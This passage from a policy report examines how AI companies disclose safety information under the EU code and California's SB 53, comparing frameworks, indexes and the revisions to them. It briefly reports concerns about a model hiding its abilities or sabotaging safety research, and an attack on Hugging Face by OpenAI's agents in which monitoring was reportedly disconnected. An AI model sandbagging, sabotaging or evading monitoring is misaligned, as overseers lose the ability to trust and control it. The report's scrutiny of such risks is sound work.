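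The redactions METR reviewed were not a random sample. Anthropic knew that METR would read the redacted passages and comment on them in public, which gave it a strong incentive to redact carefully. A company that publishes a summary without an outside reviewer lacks that incentive. In both cases, Anthropic also reported that the risk was low, and METR agreed. A company that found a serious danger would have more to hide and more reason not to invite a reviewer.

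## What companies publish when they decide what to leave out

For most safety documents, the company removes what it wants to protect and outsiders see only the published version. The two sabotage reports that METR reviewed are exceptions, because METR also saw the redacted passages. Several groups have scored or counted safety documents, but none has measured how much companies leave out.

### What the EU signatories have published

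At least seven of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored have signed the EU code's safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had published a framework, at least in draft, by March 2025, and the code came out in July, so the code can't be why they published them.

Mistral AI also signed the code. In Seoul it promised to publish a framework by early 2025, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still recommending that Mistral publish one. The delay isn't necessarily a breach of the code, because Mistral may have no model with systemic risk.

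It is much harder to find out which signatories have published summaries of their model reports. There seems to be no public register showing who has, when, or whether they marked what they removed. Several publish system cards, which can probably serve as summaries because the code requires so little of a summary. But readers can't tell whether a company regards its system card as its EU summary, or how the card differs from the report it sent to the AI Office. Some older models may not have a report yet, since the Future of Life Institute says companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

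Officials already maintain the list of signatories on the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. They could add a link to each company's framework and summaries, with dates, with very little work.

### What three companies promise to publish

Companies state in their frameworks what they intend to publish and the grounds on which they may withhold information. The table compares three of these frameworks, using the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote from OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

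| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scope of the tests and results for each capability it tracks, for major releases | Evidence and analysis in a risk report every three to six months | "Relevant evaluations" |
| Safeguards | Described for models above the High threshold | Described in each risk report | Apparently shared in detail with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |
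| Reasons for release | Its reasoning for the decision | The risk that remains, and whether the benefits justify it | The model's risk classification |
| Grounds for leaving things out | "Such as to protect intellectual property or safety" | Intellectual property, safety and security, legal duties, privacy | Information hazards |
| Marking of removals | No promise in the clause | Discloses each redaction and tries to give a reason | No promise in the clause |

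OpenAI's clause is the loosest of the three. It introduces intellectual property and safety with the words "such as", so the company could cite other reasons for withholding information. The clause also lets OpenAI summarise a passage instead of redacting it. SB 53 requires companies to describe and justify redactions, but a company that summarises a passage can argue that it hasn't redacted anything.

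Microsoft's clause mentions no commercial exception, which sounds stricter, but Microsoft decides which evaluations are relevant.

The published documents differ in what they let readers check. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives scores for its biology tests alongside thresholds set in advance, so readers can compare the two. It also explains in general terms which details of the model's cyberattacks it withholds. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 marked five redactions and gave a reason for each, so readers can count the gaps. A good report would let readers do both, and either company could write one without revealing secrets.

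### Promises and practice

In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving lower marks for "we may" than for "we will". Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI each scored 75% for promising to tell the public about risks. Google DeepMind scored 25% because it named the capabilities it tracks but didn't commit to publishing system cards. Anthropic scored highest on sharing test results with the public, governments and staff, at 77%, followed by OpenAI and Microsoft at 64%, and the lowest score was zero. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

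These scores measure what companies promise in one kind of document, not whether they keep those promises or whether a well-described process is any good. Two companies' conduct differed greatly from their scores. xAI scored 75% but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. Google DeepMind, which scored 25%, has published safety documents for some of its major models. The July 2026 index, which covered conduct as well as promises, gave Google DeepMind a B- for sharing information and xAI a D.

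Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Companies could therefore publish much stronger commitments using only existing practices. The figure warrants a little caution because a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a lot, and 16 of the 65 top scores came from outside the five leading developers. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42, one of the high scorers, write its framework.

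According to the study, two companies weakened their frameworks. In August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give vetted testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had used an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, to partly define one threshold for AI that automates AI research. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration over "historical rates", which is harder to test. Neither company clearly justified its changes. People could compare the wording only because the old and new versions were both public, which is an argument for publishing frameworks even when their contents are disappointing.

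### What the indexes measure

The July 2026 index covered nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

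Its best-known finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The reviewers said this had undermined frameworks across the industry, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. The finding concerns what companies promise to do, and a company that has given up its promise to pause could still publish an excellent report on a model.

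The index measures disclosure less well than the heading "Information Sharing" suggests. One of the ten indicators under that heading is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. None of them measures how complete a system card is or what a company redacted. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify company claims and that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

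The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, comes closer to measuring disclosure itself. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing power, where they have the strongest commercial reasons for secrecy, and about how people use their models. A low total score therefore isn't good evidence that a company is hiding safety findings.

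The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine large Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of the 31 had results by the time of launch, so people could use the other 22 before they could read the results. For 813 releases, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety information but no result that qualified.

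The percentage depends heavily on how one counts models. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship's results to its other sizes and versions, and 116 of the 857 were research models. A company that published thorough tests of one flagship and released it with seven smaller versions would get credit for one release in eight, or 12.5%, while a company that released only the flagship would get 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these rates, and its report had no comparable figures for American developers, who also release small versions.

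Another of its findings, on Chinese developers, doesn't have this problem. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, though the companies may have run such tests privately. China's binding rules mostly govern applications and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. The finding therefore gives some idea of what companies publish when the law doesn't require it.

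### Anthropic's policy revision of 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy tied protections to fixed levels of capability, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place. In version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors do. It also replaced the fixed levels with a requirement for a strong argument that the risks are acceptable.

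Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it can revise. When it releases a new model, it must also explain how the model changes the picture in the last risk report. For a model used only by its staff, it has 30 days to do this after realising that an update is needed. The policy separately sets out what Anthropic thinks every developer should have to do, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do all of it alone.

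Anthropic defends its revised policy by arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argued that the policy was meant to put pressure on the company to reduce risks, to try out practices that others could adopt, and to build a shared understanding of the dangers, and that the new version still does these things. On this reading, Anthropic has moved from using thresholds to state what it would do in some future situation to reporting how large the risk is now. The reports are supposed to include risks that competitors' models also pose, which a company might otherwise play down. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, explained its revision at length.

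Critics read the same change as a retreat. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". On this view, the old levels were useful because they bound Anthropic even when keeping its word became difficult. A company that has to convince only itself can always find a good argument, and the new policy sets no fixed test that a finished model must pass before release. thezvi also doubted that reports every three to six months could keep up with a new model every two months, though the updates for new models partly address this.

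Anthropic's February risk report supports arguments for both regular reports and fixed commitments. METR found the report's evidence on automated research inadequate, and the public learned this because there was a regular report to review. But METR could only ask for better evidence. With a fixed threshold, critics could also have argued about whether the model had crossed it and what Anthropic then had to do. Regular reports seem useful alongside fixed commitments, but they seem a poor substitute unless a law or regulator imposes consequences.

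### A complaint under SB 53

The first prominent complaint under California's law came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them.

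OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

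OpenAI's defence depends on its finding about the model's long-range autonomy, which outsiders can't check. The company has no definitive test for this, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project could bring the complaint because OpenAI had published its framework and a report on the model, but only OpenAI has the evidence needed to settle it. There would have been much less to dispute if the framework had stated clearly when the safeguards applied.

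The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Officials have acted more openly over the attack on Hugging Face. In their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, state attorneys general told the company that it may have broken consumer-protection, privacy and other laws. They based this on facts "already in the public record", and quoted a report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. California's Attorney General has since sued over the attack. These actions are mainly about what OpenAI's agents did and whether the company could control them. Officials have less basis for acting over a thin or late report, because there is rarely a victim when a company leaves something out.

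Some of the clearest failures to publish fall outside the law. SB 53 would now require xAI to publish a report by the time it released a model like Grok 4, but xAI released Grok 4 almost six months before the law took effect.

### Whether the law changed practice

Companies published more as the legal deadlines approached. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and the July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had produced fuller ones. But the index also reported that these frameworks still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

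In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its existing voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive. This kind of split may become more common, because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law. A cautious company could put its minimum commitments in that document and its ambitions in another, although the ban on misleading statements would still limit what it could say in the second. thezvi wondered whether Anthropic describes its roadmap as goals rather than commitments to avoid violating the laws in California and New York, but Anthropic may simply expect its plans to change.

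Reports on individual models seem to have changed less. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the EU duties began and almost five months before SB 53 took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI's tests included virology troubleshooting and faulty laboratory protocols, and it treated the model as High in biology. The Astra card, published after both laws became enforceable, covers the same two subjects and reports the same classification. It has much more on cybersecurity, but Astra is also far more dangerous than GPT-5 in that area, so the laws may not be the reason.

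Grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* allow a rough comparison of the industry before and after SB 53. The evidence for the 2025 edition ended on 8 November 2025, before the law took effect, and the evidence for the next edition ended five months after it took effect. Of the five American companies, Meta rose from D to D+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, xAI fell from D to F, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the same grades. OpenAI's fall may mean almost nothing, since its new score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The institute also added two indicators and a reviewer, and the grades cover much more than publication. The grades show no sign that the law improved matters, but a modest improvement in what companies disclose probably wouldn't show up in them.

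Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). It is also still early for the EU's rules, which the Commission could not enforce until August 2026, two months after the latest index's evidence cutoff.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) lists what leading companies had already said publicly about each safety measure in the Code's third draft. Repeating this with the companies' current documents would be a better test, because it would show which measures they now say more about. Including developers that neither law covers would help separate the effect of the law from a general trend towards longer documents.
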